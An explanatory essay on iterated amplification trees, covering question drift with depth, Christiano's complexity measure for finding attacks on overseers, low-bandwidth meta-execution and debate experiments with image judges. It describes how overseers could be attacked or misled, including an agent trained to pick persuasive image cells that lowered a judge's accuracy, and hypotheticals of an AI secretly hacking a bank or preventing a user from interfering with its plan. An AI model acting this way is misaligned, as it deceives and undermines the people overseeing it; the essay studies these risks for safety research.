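# How questions change with depth in amplification trees, and whether people can still answer them well

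## Amplification trees and the questions they generate

An amplification tree is a method for answering a question that is too large for one person. The person who receives the question splits it into subquestions and hands each to another answerer, who may split it again. Each answerer who splits a question combines the answers to its subquestions into a reply and passes it back up the tree. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea to train AI systems on work that no human can check directly. In his version, every answerer is a copy of the same person or a model that imitates that person.

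A machine learning system needs some measure of how well it is doing, but for some tasks a person can't provide one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting for results takes years. A short-term proxy such as user satisfaction is easy to measure, but a system that optimises hard for it may learn to manipulate its users. The paper instead proposes building the large judgement out of small ones that a person can make. Whether people can still make them many levels below the original question depends on what the questions there look like.

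### Copies of one person, and models that stand in for them

The unlimited ideal goes by the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Every node holds the same human, who can consult further copies, who can consult further copies in turn. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a finite version: a procedure takes a task and a budget of *n* calls to a human worker, and HCH is the case where *n* has no limit. (Ought is a non-profit that studied whether people can solve hard problems this way.)

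The worked example is "What is 351 × 5019?" A worker who cannot do the whole multiplication can ask one copy of themselves for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, then add the two replies to 5019 and answer 1,761,669. Each copy sees only its own question and the replies to whatever it asks. The scheme works only if people pass down smaller questions than they received, because if each person forwards the question unchanged, nobody ever answers it. Each branch ends in a primitive question, which is one that somebody answers directly.

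Nobody can summon copies of a person, so Christiano and colleagues grow an approximation in two alternating steps. In the amplification step a human H receives a question, puts a subquestion to the current model X, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer. In the distillation step X trains on the resulting questions and answers, until it can produce quickly what H and several copies of X produced slowly. Then the cycle repeats with the better X. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) puts the loop in a single line:

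$$A \leftarrow \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A))$$

At the start, X replies at random, and H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a network's quick judgements guide a long search through possible moves, and the network is then trained to predict what the search will choose. The rules of Go determine who won, but in amplification the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and combines replies.

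Each round of training uses one level of decomposition. After ten successful rounds, X stands in for a tree roughly ten levels deep, although nobody built the full tree and no human answered the questions at the bottom. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict what H would do, which saves H's time. So the overseer at a node, meaning whoever answers the question there, may be a person or a model that imitates one.

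Cotra lists conditions the loop must meet, including that amplification must not introduce aims the human does not share. She is hopeful because she expects each copy to keep acting as a human assistant would. That is easy to accept in her example, where a personal assistant has one copy schedule a client's meetings, another handle the lunch order and another manage the household budget, because people do these things every day. It is harder to accept when the subquestions no longer resemble everyday tasks.

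### Two branches of one tree

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues sketch how a tree might compare two designs for a public transit system. That comparison is the root question, the one an outside user submits to the whole tree. A question's depth is the number of decomposition steps between it and the root. Two of the branches are as follows.

| Depth | Branch on usefulness | Branch on cost |
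|---|---|---|
| 0 | Which of the two designs is better? | Which of the two designs is better? |
| 1 | Compare the usefulness of the two designs | Compare their total cost |
| 2 | Estimate general performance characteristics | Decide how to trade off immediate against distant costs |
| 3 | Compare average speeds and waiting times | Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences |

Transit planners routinely deal with speeds and waiting times. They can consult timetables, and once the system is running, anyone with a watch can check the estimate.

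"Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences" means deciding how much less a benefit should count merely because it comes later. No measurement settles that, and few people outside economics and philosophy face the question so abstractly. The overseer who receives it may also no longer know that it came from a question about buses. Without that context, it is unclear whether "our" means the city's residents, its council, or the people who run the AI system, though this was obvious three steps up the tree.

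Yet the answer can decide the root question. Suppose one design costs 110 million at once, while the other costs 60 million at once and 4 million a year for twenty years. If the overseers settle on a discount rate of 1% a year, the second design costs about 132 million in present value, so the first is cheaper. At 7%, the second costs about 102 million and is the cheaper one.

The sketch is only an illustration, but it shows that someone who breaks questions down sensibly can get from bus routes to moral philosophy in three steps. Christiano and colleagues stress that such a decomposition need not be efficient, as long as the subanswers help at all.

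### Drift and the density ratio

One branch proves little, since anybody can pick out an odd one. What matters is how often each question arises, which is the question distribution. At the root it is simply the mix of questions that users bring. Deeper down it has a recursive definition: draw a question at depth *d*, then draw one of its subquestions at random, and the result is a draw from depth *d* + 1. In symbols,

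$$p_{d+1}(Q') = \sum_Q p_d(Q)\,\frac{m(Q,Q')}{n(Q)}$$

where *n(Q)* is the number of subquestions the overseer asks in order to answer *Q*, and *m(Q,Q′)* is how many of them are *Q′*. A draw that hits a primitive question stops there, and the remaining probabilities need rescaling so that they sum to one.

In the transit tree, the root, the usefulness question and the performance question each have three subquestions, so a random draw reaches average speeds with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The cost question has four subquestions, so the draw reaches time preferences with probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/36. (Both figures assume that the branch on risks, which Christiano and colleagues leave unexpanded, also reaches depth three.) Each question appears once in the tree, and the probabilities differ only because the cost question has more subquestions than the usefulness question. Where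 every node has the same number of subquestions, drawing at random and counting nodes give the same distribution.

Drift is the change in this distribution as depth increases. It stops if questions at some depth produce subquestions of the same kinds in the same proportions. Drift can happen without anyone deliberately asking strange questions, because people ordinarily ask about what they care about, whereas a subquestion is asked because it would help answer the question above it. Average speeds come up only under questions about transport, but time preferences could come up under questions about a transit plan, a pension scheme, a vaccination programme or a dam. A tree that serves many users may therefore collect more and more questions of that general sort as it deepens. This convergence is also useful, because someone could justify the effort of studying a question properly once if it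 turns up under thousands of roots.

To say how far a question has drifted takes a baseline. The density ratio is the number of times more common a kind of question is at some depth than among ordinary questions:

$$r_d(K) = \frac{p_d(K)}{b(K)}$$

with *b* for the ordinary distribution. Suppose that one ordinary question in a million concerns intrinsic time preferences. Against 1 in 36 at depth three of the transit tree, the ratio is about 28,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary questions would most likely contain none of the kind, while 10,000 draws from depth three would contain about 278.

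The ratio also limits how much a good record on ordinary questions is worth. Let *e(Q)* be the chance that an overseer gets *Q* wrong, let ε be the average error rate on ordinary questions, and suppose no single question has a density ratio above *R* at depth *d*. Then the error rate at that depth is

$$\sum_Q p_d(Q)\,e(Q) = \sum_Q b(Q)\,r_d(Q)\,e(Q) \le R\,\varepsilon$$

provided that errors depend on the question and not on its place in the tree. With one error in a thousand and a ratio of at most 100, overseers go wrong on no more than a tenth of the deep questions. With a ratio of 28,000 the bound is above one and guarantees nothing. They might still do perfectly well; the ordinary record just gives no assurance of it.

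Which baseline to use is partly a matter of choice. For a trained model, the natural one is the set of questions it trained on. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that this set has to cover both the questions of real interest and every subquestion that arises in answering them. Outside toy problems, they leave it to the system's designer to ensure that it does.

### Most of the tree is at the bottom

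If deep questions were rare, their oddity would hardly matter. They are nearly all of the tree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper on protocols in which AI systems argue before a judge, puts the cost of visiting every bottom node at *q^d* queries for a tree with *q* subquestions per node and depth *d*. With three subquestions per node and ten levels of decomposition, the whole tree has

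$$1 + 3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{10} = 88{,}573$$

nodes. Of these, 59,049 (two thirds) are at the bottom, and 96% lie in the last three levels. Somebody who carefully reviews the root and the two levels below it has looked at 13 nodes. Wider trees are more lopsided still: with ten subquestions per node, nine tenths of the nodes are at the bottom.

Ought notes that more calls to the human make it more likely that one of them fails. If each overseer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of blundering, a tree of 88,573 nodes would contain at least one blunder about 59% of the time. One blunder doesn't necessarily make the root answer wrong, because the overseer above may notice it if they are careful enough.

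*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) studies systems where one language model works at every node of a tree of tasks. It describes supervision in such trees as scarce and uneven, and finds that using a separate judge at each node scales poorly.

Many of the 59,049 bottom questions could be repeats, and Ought suggests storing each reply so that nobody has to answer the same question twice. This saves labour and makes careful checking more practical, but a wrong reply, once stored, is reused wherever the question recurs.

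### Unusual, unreliable, exploitable

Concerns about questions deep in an amplification tree often combine three claims: that the questions are unusual, that people answer them less reliably, and that someone can exploit the errors. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

The claim that deep questions are unusual is about how often such questions come up, so a researcher can test it by comparing deep questions with ordinary ones, without knowing the answers. The claim doesn't imply anything about how well people can answer deep questions. Hardly anyone has ever needed to know 50 × 5019, but any careful adult can work it out.

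Reliability is about error rates, so testing it requires questions whose answers someone can check. People can be unreliable even on ordinary questions. For example, another depth-three question in the transit tree asks for comparable projects and their costs, which is routine work for a planning office but something planners often get badly wrong. The weaker complaint that nobody has tested people on such questions is often mistaken for a complaint about reliability. A lack of testing is a reason to be uncertain about people's answers, but it doesn't show that the answers are bad.

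Errors are exploitable only if they are predictable and an adversary, or a search process inside the tree, can reach the questions that trigger them. An overseer who reliably gives way to a certain kind of argument is therefore much easier to exploit than one who errs at random in both directions. Because every node holds the same person, another copy asked for a second opinion repeats the mistake. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, adds that one corrupted copy could corrupt others, and that larger trees give corruption more chances to start.

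Christiano makes a respectable case in *Universality and Security Amplification* (2018) that questions instead get safer with depth. Suppose that, under some measure of complexity, a group can always answer a question by breaking it into strictly less complex pieces, down to foundational questions too simple to break further. If even the simplest input that could turn a person against the task is more complex than those foundational questions, then no overseer ever has to see such an input. The bottom of the tree, where most of the nodes are, would be its safest part. Christiano calls this a hope, and says realising it would require, among other things, a suitable notion of complexity, an argument that harder questions always split into simpler ones, and an argument that all the foundational questions are safe.

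Multiplication fits this picture well. 351 × 5019 eventually breaks down into single-digit sums, on which schools have tested people more thoroughly than on almost anything else. The transit tree fits less well. "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences" is only five words long, but it is not quick to answer and not often asked. If we measured complexity by length alone, we would treat this question as harmless. If we measured it by how often people meet a question, we might not, unless enough different root questions led to this one.

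Neither example can be assumed to be typical. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks decompose usefully as an open problem. The shape of the tree means that most of its questions are deep. We need evidence to tell whether those questions are unusual, whether people answer them badly, and whether anyone can exploit this. Each of these three claims has to be tested separately for each proposal, experiment and running system.

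## Christiano's 2018 measure of how unusual a subquestion is

Christiano's hope that questions get safer with depth depends on a measure of complexity, which he proposes in Part I of *Universality and Security Amplification*. The measure depends only on how often a well-meaning person would pick the question if they chose questions at random, not on its length or difficulty. One way of picking is to take a subquestion of another random question, so a question that people hardly ever ask each other can still count as simple if many other questions lead to it.

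### What counts as an attack

Christiano considers a person or machine that communicates by text and normally cooperates, meaning it is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. An attack is a sequence of messages that makes it stop cooperating.

Using several copies of a person guards against accidental failures better than against attacks. Christiano supposes that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Two copies of him would hardly ever feel the urge on the same day, so the others could overrule the one who did. But if a clever argument convinces him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies of him would convince all ten. He has also imagined a phrase that makes a person fail whenever they read it, and a thought experiment that upsets people so much that they answer irrationally.

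Christiano uses "security amplification" to mean combining many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He wants each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. Ten rounds of doubling would make an attack about a thousand times harder to find, while ten rounds that each added a day's work would add only ten days.

Decomposition is supposed to make a group harder to attack than any of its members. If the group can split every input into pieces too simple to be an attack on one person, the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

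### Picking a question at random

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He thinks of every strategy that isn't actively evil, chooses one at random and follows it. He might produce a random string of characters (5% of the time), ask about something in his own life (2%), divide all possible questions into a hierarchy and flip a coin at each fork (15%), or do something else (80%). These figures add up to 102%, so they are only illustrative.

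One strategy matters more than the others. He picks a random question by the same procedure and then takes a random subquestion that arises in answering it. For concreteness, he supposes that he does this half the time. The chance that the whole procedure produces a question *Q* is µ(*Q*), and the complexity of *Q* is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and a question with one more bit is half as common.

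Christiano also defines complexity for a whole distribution η, as the largest value of log(η(*Q*)/µ(*Q*)) over all questions *Q*. This is the logarithm of the highest density ratio, so the bound on error rates applies. An error rate of one in a million on µ means a rate of at most about one in a thousand on a distribution with a complexity of 10 bits. This makes µ a useful baseline for testing if the distributions inside real trees aren't much more complex than that.

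If η produces a question once in a billion draws and µ practically never does, that one question makes the whole distribution η count as extremely complex. Christiano therefore suggests using the lowest complexity of any distribution that is almost the same as η.

### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

Someone might ask "When did [a] happen?" to find out whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or to find out whether the Spanish flu caused [a]. The more questions lead to a subquestion, the more chances µ has to produce it.

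Call the subquestion *Q′* and the questions that lead to it its parents, *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, and suppose that every question has *N* subquestions. The procedure looks for a subquestion half the time. It then draws the parent *Q*ᵢ with probability µ(*Q*ᵢ), and picks *Q′* from among the *N* subquestions with probability 1/*N*. Adding this up over all the parents gives

$$\mu(Q') \ge \sum_i \frac{1}{2}\cdot\mu(Q_i)\cdot\frac{1}{N} = \frac{\sum_i \mu(Q_i)}{2N}$$

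This is a lower bound because other strategies may also produce *Q′*.

A subquestion is simpler than its parent if it is more common under µ. The bound guarantees this when the parent accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the combined probability of all the parents, so that someone who sees only the subquestion has less than that chance of guessing the parent correctly. With *N* = 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1 in 32, or 1 in 2⁵, so each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

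Suppose a subquestion has 64 parents, each with the same probability *m*. The bound gives it a probability of at least 64*m*/32 = 2*m*, so it is at least twice as likely as each parent and at least one bit simpler. With 8 equally likely parents, the bound is 8*m*/32 = *m*/4, so the subquestion could be simpler than its parents or up to two bits more complex.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect better than the bound. First, people may ask a subquestion for its own sake. They probably ask when the First World War ended more often than they ask whether its end caused the Depression. Second, a tree receives varied questions, which in effect gives each subquestion more parents.

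Without this help, the bound is hard to meet. If all the questions at one level are equally likely, each has 16 subquestions, and every subquestion must have 32 parents, then the next level can contain only 16/32, or half, as many different questions. The number of different questions would have to halve at every level, so getting from 10³⁰ to 10⁸ would take about 73 levels.

Discarding information can also make a question impossible to answer. Discarding five bits a level removes 100 bits over twenty levels. Some of that is irrelevant detail, but some may be needed, such as whose time preferences are at issue in the transit tree. "When did it happen?" has far more parents than "When did the Wall Street crash happen?", but nobody can answer it. A decomposition therefore has to keep what the next person needs and discard the rest, and µ measures only how much it discards.

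### Testing the simplest questions

Even if questions get simpler, the simplest ones have to be safe. Christiano asks how many random questions a tester would have to draw before finding an attack on a careful person, such as a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about every problem anyone has thought of. He estimates that one tester, working 40 hours a week at one question every 30 seconds, would get through about 200,000 questions a year, and ten testers would get through about two million.

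At that rate, 10⁸ questions would take 500 person-years. But Christiano suspects that people who look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. If the factor is 50, ten testers could do the equivalent of 10⁸ random draws in a year. They could also generate many questions at once and try only the ones that look dangerous, or combine the search with collecting training data.

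Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack (a complexity of about 27 bits), and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. These figures are guesses, and he doesn't report having searched for attacks. He adds that if a search did find some, it would probably be possible to strengthen the overseer against them.

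The test only works for attacks that testers can recognise. They can easily tell when an overseer starts refusing to answer or making threats. But if a certain wording always leads the overseer to undervalue the future, the reply looks like an honest opinion about time preferences, and the testers would need a better answer of their own to notice the error.

Some questions may also trigger a faulty intuition even though they are too simple to split. Christiano considers questions that a person can answer in twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer. He suggests asking many versions with the details changed, looking for reasons why intuition might be unreliable on that subject, and treating the person's reaction as only one piece of evidence. This would help when a question misleads people only in one wording, but it would not remove a prejudice that shows up in every version.

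### How many of the test questions come from deep in the tree

Christiano doesn't calculate how often µ produces deep questions, but his definitions determine the answer. Let *p*₀ be the distribution he gets from all the strategies other than taking a subquestion, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the distributions one level down, two levels down and so on. Half of µ is *p*₀, and the other half is µ itself moved one level down. Substituting this definition into itself repeatedly gives

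$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}p_0 + \tfrac{1}{4}p_1 + \tfrac{1}{8}p_2 + \dots = \sum_{d=0}^{\infty} 2^{-(d+1)}\,p_d$$

The same equation appears in Personalized PageRank, a method of ranking web pages, people or papers by how closely they connect to a chosen starting point. *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank* (Lofgren, 2015) describes it as a random walk along links that stops with probability α at each step. Each item's score is the probability that the walk ends there, and a walk has length ℓ with probability α(1 − α)^ℓ. For µ, the links run from questions to subquestions and α is one half.

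Pages without outgoing links need a special rule. When a walk tries to leave one, Lofgren sends it to an artificial dead end. Primitive questions raise the same problem because they have no subquestions. If a draw that tries to go below a primitive question produces nothing, the numbers of draws in this table are the most a tester could expect.

| Depth | Share of draws from µ | Expected number in 10⁸ draws | Highest attack rate at that depth consistent with finding none (95% confidence) |
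|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 50 million | 1 in 17 million |
| 3 | 1 in 16 | 6.25 million | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 48,828 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 48 | 1 in 16 |
| 30 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 0.05 | no limit |

Seven in eight draws come from the top three levels, although most of a tree's nodes are at the bottom. Even a set of 10⁸ test questions would probably contain none from depth 30.

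Skilled testers might make up some of the difference. If each question they try is worth 1,000 random draws, their 10⁸ questions are equivalent to 10¹¹ draws, about 47 of which would come from depth 30. This assumes that they are as good at spotting promising attacks among the strange questions at depth 30 as among ordinary ones.

They could also change the mix, since they don't have to take subquestions exactly half the time. If 10⁸ questions were spread evenly over depths 0 to 30, about 3.2 million would come from each depth. This would test deep questions better than drawing from µ, but someone has to produce those questions, and each one at depth 30 takes thirty decompositions in a row. Overseers often choose their next subquestion after reading the reply to the last one, so generating realistic questions also requires many answers. The deep questions may then change as training improves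 the model that supplies those answers.

### Whether drift settles down

Under Christiano's definition of µ, testing therefore covers deep questions only if they resemble shallower ones. Suppose the question distribution stops changing at depth three. Of the 10⁸ draws, 12.5 million come from depth three or deeper, and each tests depth 30 as well as a draw from depth 30 would. If none of them is an attack, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in four million deep questions is an attack. A tree of 88,573 nodes would then have at most about a 2% chance of containing one.

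Now suppose the distribution keeps changing with depth. The only evidence about depth 20 is then the 48 draws from depth 20, and even if none of them are attacks, 6% of the questions there could still be. A tree of that depth could contain an enormous number of attacks, and the testers would have no reason to suspect it.

Testing can work even if the distribution of questions never becomes constant. For example, questions about evidence might lead to questions about definitions, which lead back to questions about evidence. The mix would then differ between odd and even levels however deep the tree goes, but testers would see both kinds near the top. But they can't allow for a kind of question that is common at depth 20 and almost absent from the first few levels.

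Drift settles down quickly for multiplication because everything ends in single-digit sums. The definitions aren't enough to tell whether it also settles down for the transit question. Someone would have to collect real subquestions and compare them level by level.

Christiano thinks it would be important for the graph that links subquestions to questions to be a small set expander. In such a graph, a large share of the links from any small group of questions lead outside the group, so no small group leads mainly to its own members.

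Suppose instead that a thousand questions about some obscure notation lead only to one another, and that µ produces one of them in every ten million draws. A test of 10⁸ questions would contain about ten of them, but a user who asks one gets a tree made up entirely of questions from this family. Such a family also defeats the argument that subquestions get simpler. If each question in the family has 16 subquestions, all from the family, then the average question has only 16 parents there, and it would need 32 to guarantee that it is simpler than its parents.

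Expansion would also help drift settle. On a graph with no bottlenecks, the starting point of a random walk soon stops affecting where it is likely to be, so trees that begin with very different root questions end up with much the same mix of questions. Small set expansion is a weaker property. It rules out small isolated families but would still allow, say, practical and philosophical questions to form two large groups with few links between them, each with its own settled mix. That could be acceptable for testing as long as questions from both groups came up often under µ. The standard definition also applies to links that run both ways, so someone would have to adapt it to the one-way links from questions to subquestions.

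But if the distribution of questions stops changing from one level to the next, their average complexity stops changing too, so the subquestions can't all be simpler than their parents, as the claim that questions keep getting simpler requires. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the questions are already simple enough to be safe when the distribution stops changing.

Christiano writes of his measure, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use." He expects people to find a better one and invites others to take up the analysis.

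### Common under µ, but still strange

A question can have low complexity under µ even if people have little experience with it. Suppose again that one ordinary question in a million is about intrinsic time preferences, but that one in a hundred questions at depth three is, because so many practical questions lead there. Depth three makes up a sixteenth of µ, so at least one in 1,600 draws from µ would be such a question. This kind of question would then have a complexity of less than 11 bits, compared with about 20 if only ordinary questions counted. It would easily be among the billion most common questions, the only ones that the "impoverished overseer" of Part II answers.

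People have no more experience of answering it than before, though they have more reason to prepare for it. So µ is a reasonable guide to which questions to test, but it can't replace a record of how well people answer them. Since µ leaves out strategies that are actively evil, it also doesn't show which questions an adversary would send into the tree.

Common questions can cause harm even when no one is attacked. Christiano points out that a group may behave badly even if every member cooperates. For example, patterns of behaviour that spread well might take over the group. He thinks applying the same kinds of amplification to whole groups would probably deal with that.

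Christiano is more worried about sensible-looking steps that add up to something harmful. In his example, one overseer asks, "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and passes on the question, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Almost any request for help could lead to that question, so it should be common under µ, and a conscientious person would try to answer it. But an answer that treats the description as final could include preventing the user from interfering with the plan. Christiano would rather ask what to do given that the description is only a best guess about the user's values, because then checking with the user remains worthwhile. A search for attacks would flag neither wording, so the overseers have to recognize the difference themselves.

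## Overseers who see only a few words at a time

If questions can be any length, there are too many to test one by one. Christiano therefore proposes limiting what each overseer may look at, enough that people could in principle work through every possible input. The resulting questions look like nothing people normally ask each other, so drift is a deliberate part of this proposal.

### Passing things on unread

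In Christiano's method, meta-execution, overseers exchange messages made of a little text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the overseer. A message might read, "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" [blue] could point to one letter or a whole library, and the overseer has to follow the pointer to find out.

An overseer can read the message behind a pointer, create a fresh copy of the overseer, send a copy a message and read the reply, or write a reply of their own, which ends their work. Reading and sending each use one operation from a budget of perhaps a billion, and anyone who asks for help has to give the helper some of what remains. Messages never change, so if an overseer asks for [purple] in sorted order, the reply points to a new list and [purple] still refers to the old one. Nobody has to wonder whether someone else was relying on the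 old list.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the scheme with Christiano at length, asked how it would interpret a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. In Christiano's procedure, an overseer splits the sentence in two at every possible place, asks for the plausible meanings of each part, and then asks which combinations make sense. Other overseers split the parts in the same way. No overseer reads the whole sentence, but one might have to say what two phrases could mean together, given that the first means [x] and the second means [y]. If the splitting continues down to single words, the tree contains 3¹⁹ (about 1.2 billion) questions about what a phrase means. The sentence contains at most 210 different phrases, so reusing stored replies would remove nearly all of that work. Christiano adds that finding a second, subtler reading would take a much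 deeper tree.

All this is meant to protect overseers from attacks. Christiano's example of a phrase that makes a person fail is "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one overseer sees "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire", and those who assemble the meaning work with pointers. An overseer could still come up with the phrase unprompted, so Christiano suggests behaving partly at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular unusual phrase. This wouldn't help if the trigger were as common as "one more". He published the idea in 2016 and later added in a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

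### How little an overseer may read

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes two models of the overseer that he found in different parts of Christiano's writing. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the task as time allows, and takes requests in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a finite set, and this limit applies to both the original question and the replies the overseer receives. Meta-execution is most useful at low bandwidth, but a high-bandwidth overseer who has time to read only one chapter of a mathematics textbook might also need it to work with ideas from the other chapters.

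Saunders converts Christiano's two reference points, 10⁸ inputs (fairly safe) and 10³⁰ (fairly unsafe), into roughly the following amounts:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

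Two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possibilities. The same number of possibilities can cover longer passages of typical English because most strings of words never occur. Saunders's figures amount to about six plausible choices for each word. The limit is on the number of different inputs, so a list of 10⁸ questions could include a few long ones.

An attack can be a sequence of messages, so the limit has to cover everything an overseer reads in one sitting. Someone who gets a two-word question and reads three two-word replies has seen one of (10⁸)⁴ = 10³² possible sequences, more than the number that worries Christiano. Yes-or-no replies add far fewer possibilities, since ten of them multiply the total by only 1,024. A low-bandwidth overseer would therefore have to ask mostly for very short answers, or hand over to a fresh copy after almost every exchange.

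### What a translator loses

Wei Dai's main objection starts from translation. A good translator has learned from a great many examples, but can use what they learned only by reading a sentence and translating it. They can't write the skill down as rules. Someone translating an English letter into French, for example, has to decide whether "you" should be *tu* or *vous*. After reading the whole page, they may know which is right without being able to list what decided it. If each word goes to a different person, nobody reads the whole page, so nobody can make the choice this way.

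In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano proposes to keep splitting tasks even though he expects translations to get worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He calls the remaining overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common questions, impoverished. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer, working together, could still become arbitrarily capable. They could get the knowledge they lack from outside, including from human translators, if they learned to weigh the benefits of outside help against the risks.

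Wei Dai doubts that this could compete with ordinary machine learning. Programs learn to translate directly from pairs of sentences, whereas the tree would first have to become good at linguistics, which may be harder to learn than translation. In his other example, a program learns to predict some property of a molecule from measurements, but a tree might have to simulate the quantum mechanics, or invent quantum mechanics if no overseer knew it. Christiano replies that the tree could use whatever pattern the program would have found. Where nobody can explain why the pattern works, someone would have to argue separately that relying on it is safe.

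Mistakes are also harder to correct. When a customer sends back a bad translation, training can adjust every part of a neural network that contributed to it. In a tree, someone has to find the faulty reply among a huge number of them, and each overseer understands only a fragment. Saunders suggested tracing the wrong word back one reply at a time. Christiano would rather add the correction to a store of past experience and rely on the tree to use it to make better decisions next time.

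### Understanding what someone wants

People can measure how much splitting the task worsens a translation. Wei Dai thinks splitting tasks would do similar damage to the abilities to understand a request and be helpful, which are much harder to measure.

When he tries to be helpful, he says roughly, he forms a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what they mean. Then he looks for an action that does what they asked and respects their values, but above all keeps them in control. Much of this depends on knowledge and judgement that he can't spell out and that an overseer who sees two words at a time can't apply. The overseer would take requests too literally. They also wouldn't know when to ask for clarification, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence has two meanings.

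Asking outside experts brings back the original problem. Showing an expert the whole situation might expose them to an attack, but an expert who sees only a fragment can't use most of what they know.

Christiano answers that a system can be bad at helping without working against anyone. Wei Dai had imagined an AI that was asked to make some money and secretly hacked into his bank because it didn't know he would think this wrong. Christiano counts that as incompetence, and would consider it much more serious if the AI hid the hack because it knew its user would object. He doesn't expect the smallest overseers to be good at understanding people, but hopes they will avoid the serious kind of failure from the start and get better at the rest as the tree grows. Wei Dai accepts that he misunderstood Christiano's aim, but still asks whether anything short of building such a system could show that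 literal-minded overseers would improve in this way.

### From pointy ears to single pixels

Christiano's best evidence that small pieces can replace a skill is a game, which Saunders quotes in full. Two players try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears, and supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily. He concluded that overseers could follow the same chain upwards, from pixels to ears to the cat.

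Going up is harder than coming down, though, because the honest player has seen the picture and knows which claims lead to the answer. Overseers who each see one pixel must find those claims among a vast number of others.

Wei Dai replied that the game works only if the judge can understand what distinguishes the two answers. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike without being able to say what the difference is, so they have no describable feature, such as "pointy ears", to start from.

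People who later played the game with photographs of cats and dogs thought honesty was an advantage, partly because a liar has to plan each claim. But one pixel could hardly show whether an animal had whiskers. Players could also agree that a pixel was dark but disagree about whether it belonged to a nose or to chest fur. One honest player won by pointing out that dogs can't have tortoiseshell coats, then worried that a judge who didn't know this might have believed an invented rule just as easily.

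OpenAI tried a version with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program trained on six randomly chosen pixels from each image. A later experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. The judge identified 60.6% of digits from random cells and 99.2% from the best four, matching a program given the whole image. On a set of small colour photographs, its accuracy rose from 39.3% with random cells to 70.2% with the best four, close to the 70.9% of a program given the whole image. Whoever picked the best cells had seen the whole image and had already settled on an answer.

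The experiment also tested an agent that chose both an answer and the cells most likely to persuade the judge of it. Across six sets of images, the agent's answers became between 3.1% and 22.8% less accurate as it got better at choosing cells. Every cell was genuine, but the judge had trained on thousands of random selections and none chosen to persuade it. Adding an opponent that also picked cells prevented the decline, though the answers were never more than 2.9% more accurate than those of an agent with no skill at choosing. Training the judge on the agent's own selections helped a great deal, and in one version the judge then identified 95.8% of digits.

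A low-bandwidth overseer has the same weakness if tested only on randomly drawn inputs. A complete check would also include the persuasive selections.

### A worker, a table and a manual

Saunders points out that if a person can receive only a limited set of inputs, someone could record what the person does with each one and replace them with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookup tables could perform a task should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

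Saunders later described three ways to picture the human in HCH. In the first, a worker called Bob gets a question of reasonable length through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He thinks briefly, asks other workers for help and replies. The case for trusting this system is that Bob means well, thinks like a human and writes messages that other people can read.

In the second, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million questions. For each one, the team specifies which subquestions to ask and provides simple code to combine the answers. Bob is no longer involved, and safety depends on how well Alice's team understood what it was doing.

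In the third, Alice's team writes a manual and Bob follows it. He acts as a compressed version of a table that would be too long to write down, but he can also use common sense. If a question contains a typo, Bob may still answer it correctly, while the table would fail unless Alice had included misspelt questions.

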